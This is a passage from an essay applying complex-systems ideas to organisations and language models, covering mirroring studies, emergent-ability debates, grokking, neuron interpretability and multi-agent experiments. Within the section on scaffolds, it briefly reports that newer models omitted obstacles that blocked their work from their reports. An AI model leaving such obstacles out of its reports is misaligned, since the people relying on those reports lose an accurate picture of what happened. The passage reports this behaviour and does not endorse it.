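| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The volunteers' product was more modular in all five product categories, by a factor of two to six. If neither kind of organisation had an advantage, this would happen only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The number of direct links did not explain the gap. The volunteers' spreadsheet, Gnumeric, had more direct links for its size than its rival, but they formed fewer long chains.

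Gnumeric was also the least modular of the volunteers' products, and it had unusually few contributors. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and the top four contributors had made about 70%. In Apache, a web server with a propagation cost below 1%, the top four had made less than 25%. MacCormack and colleagues took this as further support, since Gnumeric's organisation resembled a small team. They also acknowledged that the cause might run the other way, because a less modular program is harder for newcomers to work on.

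This uncertainty affects the whole comparison. Developers who rarely meet may create fewer connections between parts of the code, or founders may choose a modular design to attract volunteers. Volunteers may also ignore tangled projects, so only modular ones grow large enough to study. In the last case, reorganising a firm's programmers would not make its software more modular. The sample is also small, and MacCormack and colleagues matched products by type and size without checking that they had exactly the same functions.

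### The wider evidence on mirroring

Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies in *The mirroring hypothesis*. Among the 68 that examined whether mirroring occurs, the results depended heavily on the kind of organisation.

| Result | Firms and industries (50 studies) | Open collaborative projects (18 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 35 (70%) | 5 (28%) |
| Partial mirroring | 11 (22%) | 3 (17%) |
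| No mirroring | 4 (8%) | 10 (56%) |

The poor result for open projects is compatible with the software comparison because the two tested different claims. MacCormack and colleagues tested whether loosely organised groups build modular products. Many studies in the review tested whether, within one project, people whose pieces depend on each other also communicate or work as a group. Volunteers can build a modular program without doing either.

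They can do so partly because the program carries information between them. A developer reads the current code, changes it, and sees whether it still works, and the next developer starts from the result. Colfer and Baldwin compare this to how social insects coordinate. Like an ant's scent trail, the code lets people respond to one another's work without meeting. This suggests that mirroring is strongest when people have to talk to coordinate, and that better tools should weaken it.

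The other 74 studies examined whether mirroring improves performance. In the 64 about firms, mirrored organisations did well in 21 and badly in 6, while unmirrored ones did well in 13 and badly in 10. In 20, firms did well with partial mirroring, usually by learning about more of the product than they made themselves. No study reported a failure of partial mirroring, but Colfer and Baldwin suspect this is because researchers like to study successful firms.

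The failures are more useful for judging the complexity models. In all ten studies where unmirrored organisations did badly, they had divided the work into separate modules before understanding how the parts depended on one another. Ford, for example, handed the design of car modules to suppliers too quickly, and the attempt failed. In the NK model, this corresponds to acting as if K were smaller than it was.

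Other firms suffered because their organisation closely matched their product's design. Makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits on chips, had organised themselves around the existing design and could not see the advantages of connecting the components differently. They resemble Levinthal's tightly coupled firms in a changing environment. But the studies of these companies did not estimate N or K, so the cases illustrate his model more than they test it. The mirroring hypothesis also draws more on Simon and Conway than on later work on complex adaptive systems.

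### The edge of chaos

Popular management writing often advises firms to operate at the "edge of chaos", between rigid order and disorder, where they will supposedly be most creative. The physicist Norman Packard coined the phrase in the late 1980s to describe cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state according to their neighbours' states. Christopher Langton varied a number, λ, that measures how many of a grid's rules make a cell active. At low values the patterns soon froze or died out, and at high values they looked random. In a narrow range between them, he found rules that could support complex computation.

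Management has no agreed equivalent of λ, so saying that a creative firm is at the edge of chaos may only be another way of saying that it is creative. Even the original claim is disputed. Packard reported that when a genetic algorithm bred cellular automata to perform a calculation, the successful ones clustered near the critical range, but in 1993 Melanie Mitchell and two colleagues ran a similar experiment and got very different results.

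Defenders of the edge of chaos can reply that many scientific ideas began as metaphors, and that Kauffman's models contain measurable quantities such as K. Researchers can measure something similar, propagation cost, in a real product. But defenders would still need to predict the value at which performance should peak, and show that something changes abruptly there. Finding that moderately flexible firms do best would not be enough, because March's model also favours moderate turnover in some conditions, without any edge of chaos.

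### People who know the rules

The management theorist Ralph Stacey objected that simulated agents are a poor guide to people, who can reflect on the rules they follow and change them. A manager who reads March's paper might decide to slow down the training of new staff, but the agents in March's simulation cannot make that decision.

Modellers can reply that agents need not have fixed rules. Holland's agents, for instance, evolve new ones. But a programmer still decides how the rules evolve, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

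The history of the Mozilla web browser supports Stacey. When outside developers rejected its code as too complex, a team at the software company Netscape deliberately redesigned it to be more modular. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* followed the browser's structure through this redesign. According to Conway, such a close-knit team should have produced a tangled program, but the team saw the problem and worked against it.

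However, reflection does not make organisations unpredictable. Most of the studies that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed appeared more than thirty years after Conway's article, and mirroring was still common in firms. Some system architects had made mirroring an explicit goal, so knowing about a pattern can strengthen it as well as break it. Netscape's team also had a reason to act that an observer could have noticed beforehand. Stacey's objection is stronger against models that treat the rules as permanent than against predictions about what people will do under a particular pressure.

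### Models that fit almost anything

The NK model can produce firms that all converge on one form or firms that stay different for ever, depending on K. A researcher who chooses K after seeing the firms can therefore "explain" either outcome, and can also adjust the number of choices, the pattern of links and the way firms search. This flexibility is a problem for anyone trying to test a theory. *The Value of Moderate Obsession*, which presents another model of search on rugged landscapes, treats that model's "inherent flexibility" as an advantage because it lets researchers ask so many questions.

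*Pseudo-NK* attributes the NK model's limited results in economics and management partly to "mis-adaptation" when researchers brought it over from biology. It notes that no existing model seemed to combine an NK-like environment with a firm's other activities, such as production.

One could reply that a simulation can establish a general result without matching any particular firm. March reported that the pattern of his results did not depend on the number of people or facts. This is a good defence of the claim that rapid socialisation can reduce what an organisation learns. But the simulation, like Holland's artificial stock market, shows only how such an effect could arise.

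A stronger reply would be to measure the interactions first. Buzas and Dinitz proved that NK landscapes can be written as linear models with interaction terms, which statisticians routinely fit to data. In the shop example, switching from a fixed limit to judgement lowers profit by 3 when the language model answers and raises it by 4 when staff answer, so the interaction is worth 7. Researchers could estimate such figures from some firms and then predict which others will get stuck. They would need a lot of data, because ten choices form 45 pairs, and interactions among three or more choices add further terms. A single online shop would have too little data, but a chain with hundreds of branches could probably attempt it.

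## Large neural networks as complex adaptive systems

Anyone who applies these models to a firm has to estimate how the firm's choices interact. Neural networks are easier to study because researchers can record every number in the calculation, repeat the calculation as often as they like and switch off any part of the network. This makes networks a good place to test whether a description of the whole explains more than a description of the parts.

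### Units, credit and adaptation

Most researchers treat neurons as the interacting units. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. It passes the output, called its activation, to later neurons. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of neurons with "attention" layers that carry information from one position in the text to another. Information flows only forwards within a single pass, but each word fragment the model produces becomes part of the text it processes next, which creates feedback.

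A neuron cannot adjust itself, so it is not an agent in Holland's sense. The training program does the adjusting, by a method called gradient descent. It measures the network's error as a single number, the loss L, and changes every weight w by the rule

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope, or how fast the loss rises as w increases, and η is a small constant called the learning rate.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a first weight of 2 and then by a second weight of 3. An input of 1 gives 6, but the right answer is 10. The loss, defined as half the squared error, is 8. The output is 4 too low, and a small increase in the first weight raises the output by three times as much, so the slope of the loss with respect to the first weight is −4 × 3 = −12. The slope for the second weight is −4 × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.01, one update changes the weights to 2.12 and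 3.08, which raises the output to about 6.53.

In Holland's bucket brigade, credit moves back one rule per repetition, because each rule passes credit only to the rules just before it. Gradient descent gives the first weight its full share of credit after a single example, but the first weight's slope depends on the second weight, so the training program has to record the whole calculation and work backwards through it. Holland's rules need no such central record. Gradient descent also needs a calculation that changes smoothly. If a rule either fires or doesn't, strengthening it slightly may change nothing, and the slope is then zero.

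The two kinds of credit also mean different things. Holland's credit can go to a redundant rule. A slope measures how much the loss would change if one weight changed slightly. This is closer to causal influence, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if an engineer deleted a whole neuron.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) counts language models as complex adaptive systems, but of a kind that makes claims about emergence harder to establish. It distinguishes "knowledge-out" systems, such as fluids, in which simple and nearly identical parts produce complicated patterns, from "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, in which much of the structure comes from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every component of a network individually, so order in the network may reflect the training text more than any spontaneous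 organisation among the neurons.

After release the weights usually stay fixed, but other things can still change.

| What changes | How long the change lasts | What favours useful changes |
|---|---|---|
| The text the model is processing | Until the conversation ends | The model's response to results that appear in the text |
| Notes that the scaffold saves | Until someone deletes them | The rules for saving and retrieving notes |
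| The weights, if the developer retrains the model | Until the next retraining | The scores used in training |

Changing only a model's prompt can have large effects. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) describes few-shot prompting, in which a user includes a few worked examples in the prompt and the model then performs the new task without any change to its weights.

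In the online shop, if an apology calms a customer, the model might apologise again later in that conversation. It will treat the next customer as before unless the scaffold saves a note. If the developer retrains the model on highly rated conversations, the habit may spread to every shop that uses it. A released model without memory therefore adapts only within a conversation. The larger system of model, memory and developer adapts in the full sense, much as ant colonies do over generations.

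### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums, but the version with 13 billion weights scored well above chance. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion. Some techniques also helped only large models. For example, prompting a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion weights.

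They also warned that a model's failure at one size doesn't rule out success at a larger one. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion weights and no major change of design.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an entire answer of L symbols right with probability

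p^L

Suppose five models of increasing size add numbers whose sums have five digits.

| Model | Digits correct | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| B | 40% | 3 | 1% |
| C | 60% | 2 | 8% |
| D | 80% | 1 | 33% |
| E (largest) | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Each model gets one more digit right than the last, but the all-or-nothing score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because Model A answers only one question in 3,125 correctly and would probably score zero on a test of a few hundred questions.

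Krakauer and colleagues report that models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. If the answers had four digits and errors were independent, these scores would correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% of digits correct. The rise from 53% to 95% no longer looks sudden, since the model is more than thirteen times larger. The conversion is rough because carrying links errors in neighbouring digits.

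Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3. When they counted wrong symbols instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used larger tests, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit for the probability the model assigned to the right option. The team also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

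Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answers was already rising while their test scores stayed flat. They thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. The LaMDA result is a good counter to that argument, since the usual multiple-choice score is also all-or-nothing.

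The all-or-nothing score can still be the right one to use. If a customer is owed £1,250, a refund of £1,350 is wrong even though three of its four digits are correct. The model's usefulness can therefore jump even if nothing inside it changes abruptly. A developer who knows that the underlying improvement is smooth still cannot predict when the model will become useful without knowing the shape of the curve.

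Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This claim goes further than the experiments, which measured how scores change with size and did not examine how the parts of a network combine. Parts that work together could produce steady improvement as easily as a sudden jump.

### A stricter test for emergence

The debate about emergence continued after 2023, mostly with the same meaning of the word. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers and extended the discussion to harmful behaviour, such as deception, and to models trained to reason at length. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the papers in that survey equate emergence with an ability's sudden appearance.

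They think this misses the point of the concept. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density without tracking individual molecules, and this involves no jump. Similarly, showing emergence in a language model requires finding a few internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations. A high test score alone doesn't show that such variables exist.

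Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- **Scaling.** Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality.** A rapid change, like water freezing, produces a new organisation.
- **Compression.** The system itself uses a compressed representation of its data.
- **Novel bases.** The system develops an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
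- **Generalisation.** What the system learned for one task helps it with different ones.

One candidate that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without ever being shown one. Krakauer and colleagues consider this suggestive but incomplete, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they found only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

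They also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable, but it can't reuse its method for square roots on an unfamiliar problem. They define intelligence as solving many problems with a few adaptable ideas, as physicists did when they applied the inverse square law to gravity, light and sound. They consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models. Because their definition includes efficiency, a model could solve harder problems than any human and still not count as intelligent. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't limit what a model can do.

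### An abrupt change traced to its cause

The clearest example of a sudden improvement with a known mechanism comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

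The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed success is called grokking. The loss on unseen pairs, a smoother measure than accuracy, also stayed high for a long time before it fell, so the jump did not depend on using accuracy as the measure.

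The team then worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes a matter of adding rotations. For each possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes roughly

cos(w₁₄(a + b − c)) + cos(w₃₅(a + b − c)) + … , where wₖ = 2πk/113

The network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1, so the total is 5 if the frequencies have equal weight. One frequency would not be enough, because with k = 14 alone, an answer that was wrong by 8 would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The other four cosines add only about 0.4 for that answer, which brings its total to about 1.4.

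Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. They could then follow the mechanism during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed steadily before the jump. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the rotation mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers. The jump came in this last phase, when the general mechanism already existed.

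Weight decay created the pressure to discard the memorised answers. It shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step unless the training data pushed it back up. The team found no grokking without such a pressure.

This case satisfies at least two of Krakauer's conditions, compression and novel bases. The early, memorising network resembles what Krakauer and colleagues describe as the extreme of a knowledge-in system, in which internal details match external ones and no simpler model forms. In the later network, a few internal variables account for nearly all the behaviour. The case is a very favourable one because the task has an exact mathematical solution and the network is tiny.

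### Which level explains the result?

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of task at the level of single neurons. The main network, with 512 neurons, added numbers on a 23-hour clock. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11 available. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread starting points on the wave, so their errors cancel in a kind of majority vote.

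The frequencies also compete within each neuron during training. The winner is the one that happens to start strongest and with the best alignment between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and its lead grows exponentially. This competition looks a little like selection among Holland's rules, except that the competitors are patterns inside one neuron.

In networks like these, no single level is best for every purpose.

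| Level | Description | What it predicts well |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A wave with one frequency | How the neuron responds to a given pair of numbers |
| Group of neurons | Waves whose errors cancel | The damage from removing a frequency |
| Whole network | It adds on a clock | The answer to any question, once training is over |

The description of the whole is the shortest, and it is enough to predict the finished network's answers. But it fails earlier in training. Before the jump, the network already answered every training question correctly, so an observer who saw only those answers could easily have concluded that it could add. Looking inside would have shown that it was mostly memorising, and later that a general method was forming. An engineer who wants to foresee or prevent an abrupt change therefore needs the middle level too.

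### The neuron findings of autumn 2026

Language models have far more neurons and no neat mathematical solution to uncover. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as complex adaptive systems whose levels of organisation "resist reductionist analysis". Interpretability research of the time gave this view some support. The AI company Anthropic (2023) had concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons responded to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

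This view began to change in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread some of the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find that evidence.

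The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project started by Cammarata had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools explain part of the difference. Many apparently unrelated jobs also turned out to share a history. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

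Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion that Cammarata co-wrote, gives more exact results for a related model. This model contains many groups of neurons called "experts", and only a few experts process any given word fragment. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is probably easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. The team also accepts that some neurons are genuine mixtures.

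*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron adds "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs alone would suggest that it mixes computing with religion. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

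These results are a serious problem for the claim that only the whole network can be understood. If a person can describe what most neurons do, the parts are meaningful by themselves. The results do less damage to the more modest claim that a complete account in terms of parts would be too long to use. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each must keep per word fragment to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow 286,000 labelled neurons for every word fragment, so researchers will still need descriptions of groups of neurons.

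There are also reasons to wait before accepting the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A useful check would be to have the same tools label the neurons of an untrained network and see how much worse the labels predict.

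### Is a language model an agent?

Knowing what the neurons do would not settle whether the model is an agent. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran and two colleagues, requires an agent to have individuality, be an active source of its interactions and follow norms of its own. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that language models fail the first and third conditions and partly fail the second. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* and concludes that people should stop using the term "AI agent".

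Their shared starting point is self-production. A cell makes the molecules that keep it going, whereas a language model is not the product of its own activity. Barandiaran and Almendros add that the model's activity does not directly affect the model. This is true of a model with fixed weights and no memory. If a scaffold saves the model's notes, the model's activity affects what it does later, but the model still doesn't build or maintain its own weights or hardware.

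The next premise is that a language model has no goals of its own. Jaeger argues that nobody gave an organism its basic goal of staying alive, whereas people supply an algorithm's objectives and data. The premise is correct about where the goals come from, but it does little to help predict what a system will do. The same is true of Horibe and Suzuki's similar requirement.

Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that a language model does not itself start and sustain its interaction with its environment. A chatbot, for example, waits for a message. Scaffolds weaken this point because they can call the model repeatedly for hours without further messages, though a person normally starts the process.

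Jaeger has two further premises. The first, embodiment, is that an organism's physical material and the information it carries are inseparable, while engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different machines. This difference is real, but moving the shop's model to another server would not change which customers get refunds. The second is that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and they must work out what is relevant, while an algorithm operates in a "small world" of explicit, well-defined data. This second premise matters most for prediction because it implies limits on what algorithms can do.

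A functionalist would reply that agency depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of or where its goals came from. Dennett's intentional stance and the causal test of Kenton and colleagues both support this view. An engineer could apply the causal test by secretly changing the shop's payment system so that the refund command charges the customer instead. If the model sees the charge in the payment system's reply, stops using the command and finds another way to return the money, it has changed its policy because its action had a different effect, without any change in its weights. If it keeps charging customers until the developer retrains it, the model alone fails the test, and the adaptive system is the model together with its developer.

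The test can give different results for different models, or for the same model with different information, so there is no general answer for all language models. A model that passed would not refute Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that such models have autonomous agency. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having purposes. They still expect it to change human agency deeply, and they warn that dismissing it as mere statistics hides both its risks and its uses. Their criteria are suited to judging whether a model has a stake in what happens to it, while the causal test is more useful for predicting what the shop's model will do after the payment system changes.

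### Jaeger's predictions three years later

Jaeger drew conclusions about capability as well as agency, so people can now compare them with what models do.

| Claim in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Algorithms may outperform people at particular tasks | Correct |
| They cannot deal with ambiguous, ill-defined problems | Wrong for many practical problems |
| They cannot create new representations of what they know | Wrong in the ordinary sense |
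| A language model will never set its own goals | Depends on what counts as its own |
| Algorithms will not surpass people in general intelligence | Depends on the definition of general intelligence |

Research is a good test of the second claim, because much of the work consists of deciding what to try. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe what they do. This is an open-ended problem when a neuron is unfamiliar, yet the descriptions were good enough to predict when neurons would respond. People chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, as Jaeger could point out, but people also set problems for most human researchers, and nobody concludes that those researchers can't handle ambiguity. A year after Jaeger wrote that double meanings have no place in a purely formal system, Barandiaran and Almendros noted that language models could explain jokes,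 though with notable limitations.

The modular-addition network is evidence against the third claim. It was trained only on pairs of numbers and their sums, and it learned to represent the numbers as rotations, although nobody had specified that representation. Jaeger argues that whatever an algorithm finds was already present in its data. In one sense this is true of the rotations, since they follow from the structure of addition, but the same could be said of a mathematician's discovery about addition.

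The claim about goals is hard to test. Models with scaffolds routinely set intermediate goals, such as finding a missing file before repairing a program. Jaeger would trace these goals back to the person who assigned the task, and his definition lets him do this whatever the model does. The last claim is hard to test for a similar reason, because he includes setting one's own goals in the definition of general intelligence. A model could outdo people at the other six abilities on his list, including reasoning and learning, and still not count as generally intelligent.

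Jaeger also wrote that an algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent". The model issues refunds on the shop's behalf, but nobody at the shop wanted it to refund almost every rude customer. Knowing who supplied a system's goals is therefore not enough to predict what it will do once it deals with customers, colleagues and a manager.

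## Language models at work inside organisations

Researchers can test how much a model's surroundings matter by keeping the model the same and changing what is around it. They have varied the software that runs a model and the other models it works with, and they have followed firms whose staff began to use language models. Almost any account of organisations implies that behaviour will change somewhat in these cases, so a change alone does not support a systems theory. A theory predicts a result if someone could have derived the result from it beforehand. It only accommodates the result if it would have fitted the opposite result equally well, and it adds nothing if a simpler explanation already covers the facts.

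### One model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs models on it with two scaffolds. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapted one. The run with the adapted scaffold also cost less, $19,000 compared with $26,000.

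The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figures for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

| | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

With the standard scaffold, the newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one, so changing the scaffold made four to five times as much difference as changing the model. Results with the adapted scaffold don't measure how much the newer model improved, because GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum.

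Memory probably explains most of the gain. A player who forgot the reasons for every move would have to keep working out the same game again. The Decoder reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official scaffold of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and condensed old context. The company changed both settings together, so the result does not show which mattered more. ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is sensible for ranking models, but a firm needs to know how a model will perform in the scaffold the firm uses.

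These results are consistent with Ryan's idea of scope, since the ability to win the games belongs to the model and scaffold together. But the idea gives no reason to expect a gain of 37 points instead of 3, and it would have been equally consistent with a loss. The memory explanation is more specific, because it implies that the adapted scaffold should help much less in games that take only a few moves.

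Scaffolds can also change how a model behaves. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Systems theory isn't needed to explain this, because developers train these models to follow instructions. But an investigator who tested the model without Codex would get the wrong failure rate for Codex.

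### How copies of a model agree on a name

Groups of language models are a better test of systems theory because the theory includes quantitative models of how groups reach agreement. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each turn, a program picked two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy had a record of its last five turns, but its prompt did not indicate that it belonged to a larger group.

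Matches were rare at first, but eventually every copy chose the same letter. Ashery and his co-authors tested three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all but the oldest Llama agreed by round 15. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

The naming game, a mathematical model developed long before language models, had predicted this. In it, agents remember past encounters and use them to guess what the next partner will say. Its predicted curve for the rate of successful matches closely followed the observed one. The simplest explanation, that copies repeat what worked and otherwise switch, is more or less the naming game itself, so there is no obvious rival explanation.

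The theory was less successful at predicting which letter would win. All ten should have had equal chances, but each model had favourites. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. In 10,000 first turns, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By the third turn its preference for M was clear, and it depended on the copy's history:

| The copy's last two turns | Chose its last partner's letter when that was M | Chose its last partner's letter when that was Q |
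|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A success, then a failure | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A failure, then a success | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two successes | 99.9% | 98.9% |

A copy that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns. The eight histories are about equally likely by the third turn, so averaging them gives the group's preference. Copies whose last partner chose M choose M 94.6% of the time, and those whose last partner chose Q choose it 18.1%. The average is 56.3%, the figure that Ashery and colleagues report. From then on, copies meet M more often, and its lead grows.

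Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can appear without individual bias, which is true only if "individual bias" means a preference shown with an empty memory. Testing one copy alone with the right eight histories would have revealed the bias, so it is weakly emergent at most. The naming game model can account for it once somebody measures the copies' responses. The warning is still useful in practice, since developers often test a model without any history.

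The experimenters also tried to overturn established conventions by adding copies that always chose the other letter. Earlier theory had predicted that this would take 10% to 40% of the group, and experiments with people had suggested about 25%. For the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one copy among 48) to 67%. One model's groups abandoned their weaker letter even without the added copies. The theory correctly predicted tipping points in most cases, but not the share needed to reach them.

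### A test for coordination

Agreeing on a letter does not require any division of labour. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models in a group take on complementary roles. The test uses partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

total = unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + redundant + synergistic

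Information is redundant if either source alone provides it, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. For example, many staircases have a light with one switch upstairs and another downstairs. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't reveal whether the light is on, but knowing the positions of both does. Effective information compares descriptions of a system at different scales, whereas this method measures how the information is spread among the parts.

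Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that measurements alone cannot determine the four parts, because there are only three equations for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to define one part themselves. A common choice is to set the redundant part equal to the smaller of the amounts that each source provides alone.

| Sources and target | Source 1 alone | Source 2 alone | Both | Redundant | Synergistic |
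|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two switches, one light | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two thermometers in one room, hot or cold | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two separate coins, the pair of results | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule, which finds both redundancy and synergy even though the coins are unrelated. Riedl mainly used a different definition of redundancy, but it gives the same answer for the coins. The weakness matters because one of his tests uses a pair of agents' future behaviour as its target, so two agents that each repeated a habit could appear to have synergy. Comparison with shuffled data helps because one of Riedl's shuffles keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks its timing relative to the others. A score produced by separate habits should therefore remain after the shuffle.

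In the main experiment, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the copies were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they cannot reach a target of 64. Six guesses of 6 and four of 7 add up to 64, but the copies could not see one another's guesses and were not told the size of the group.

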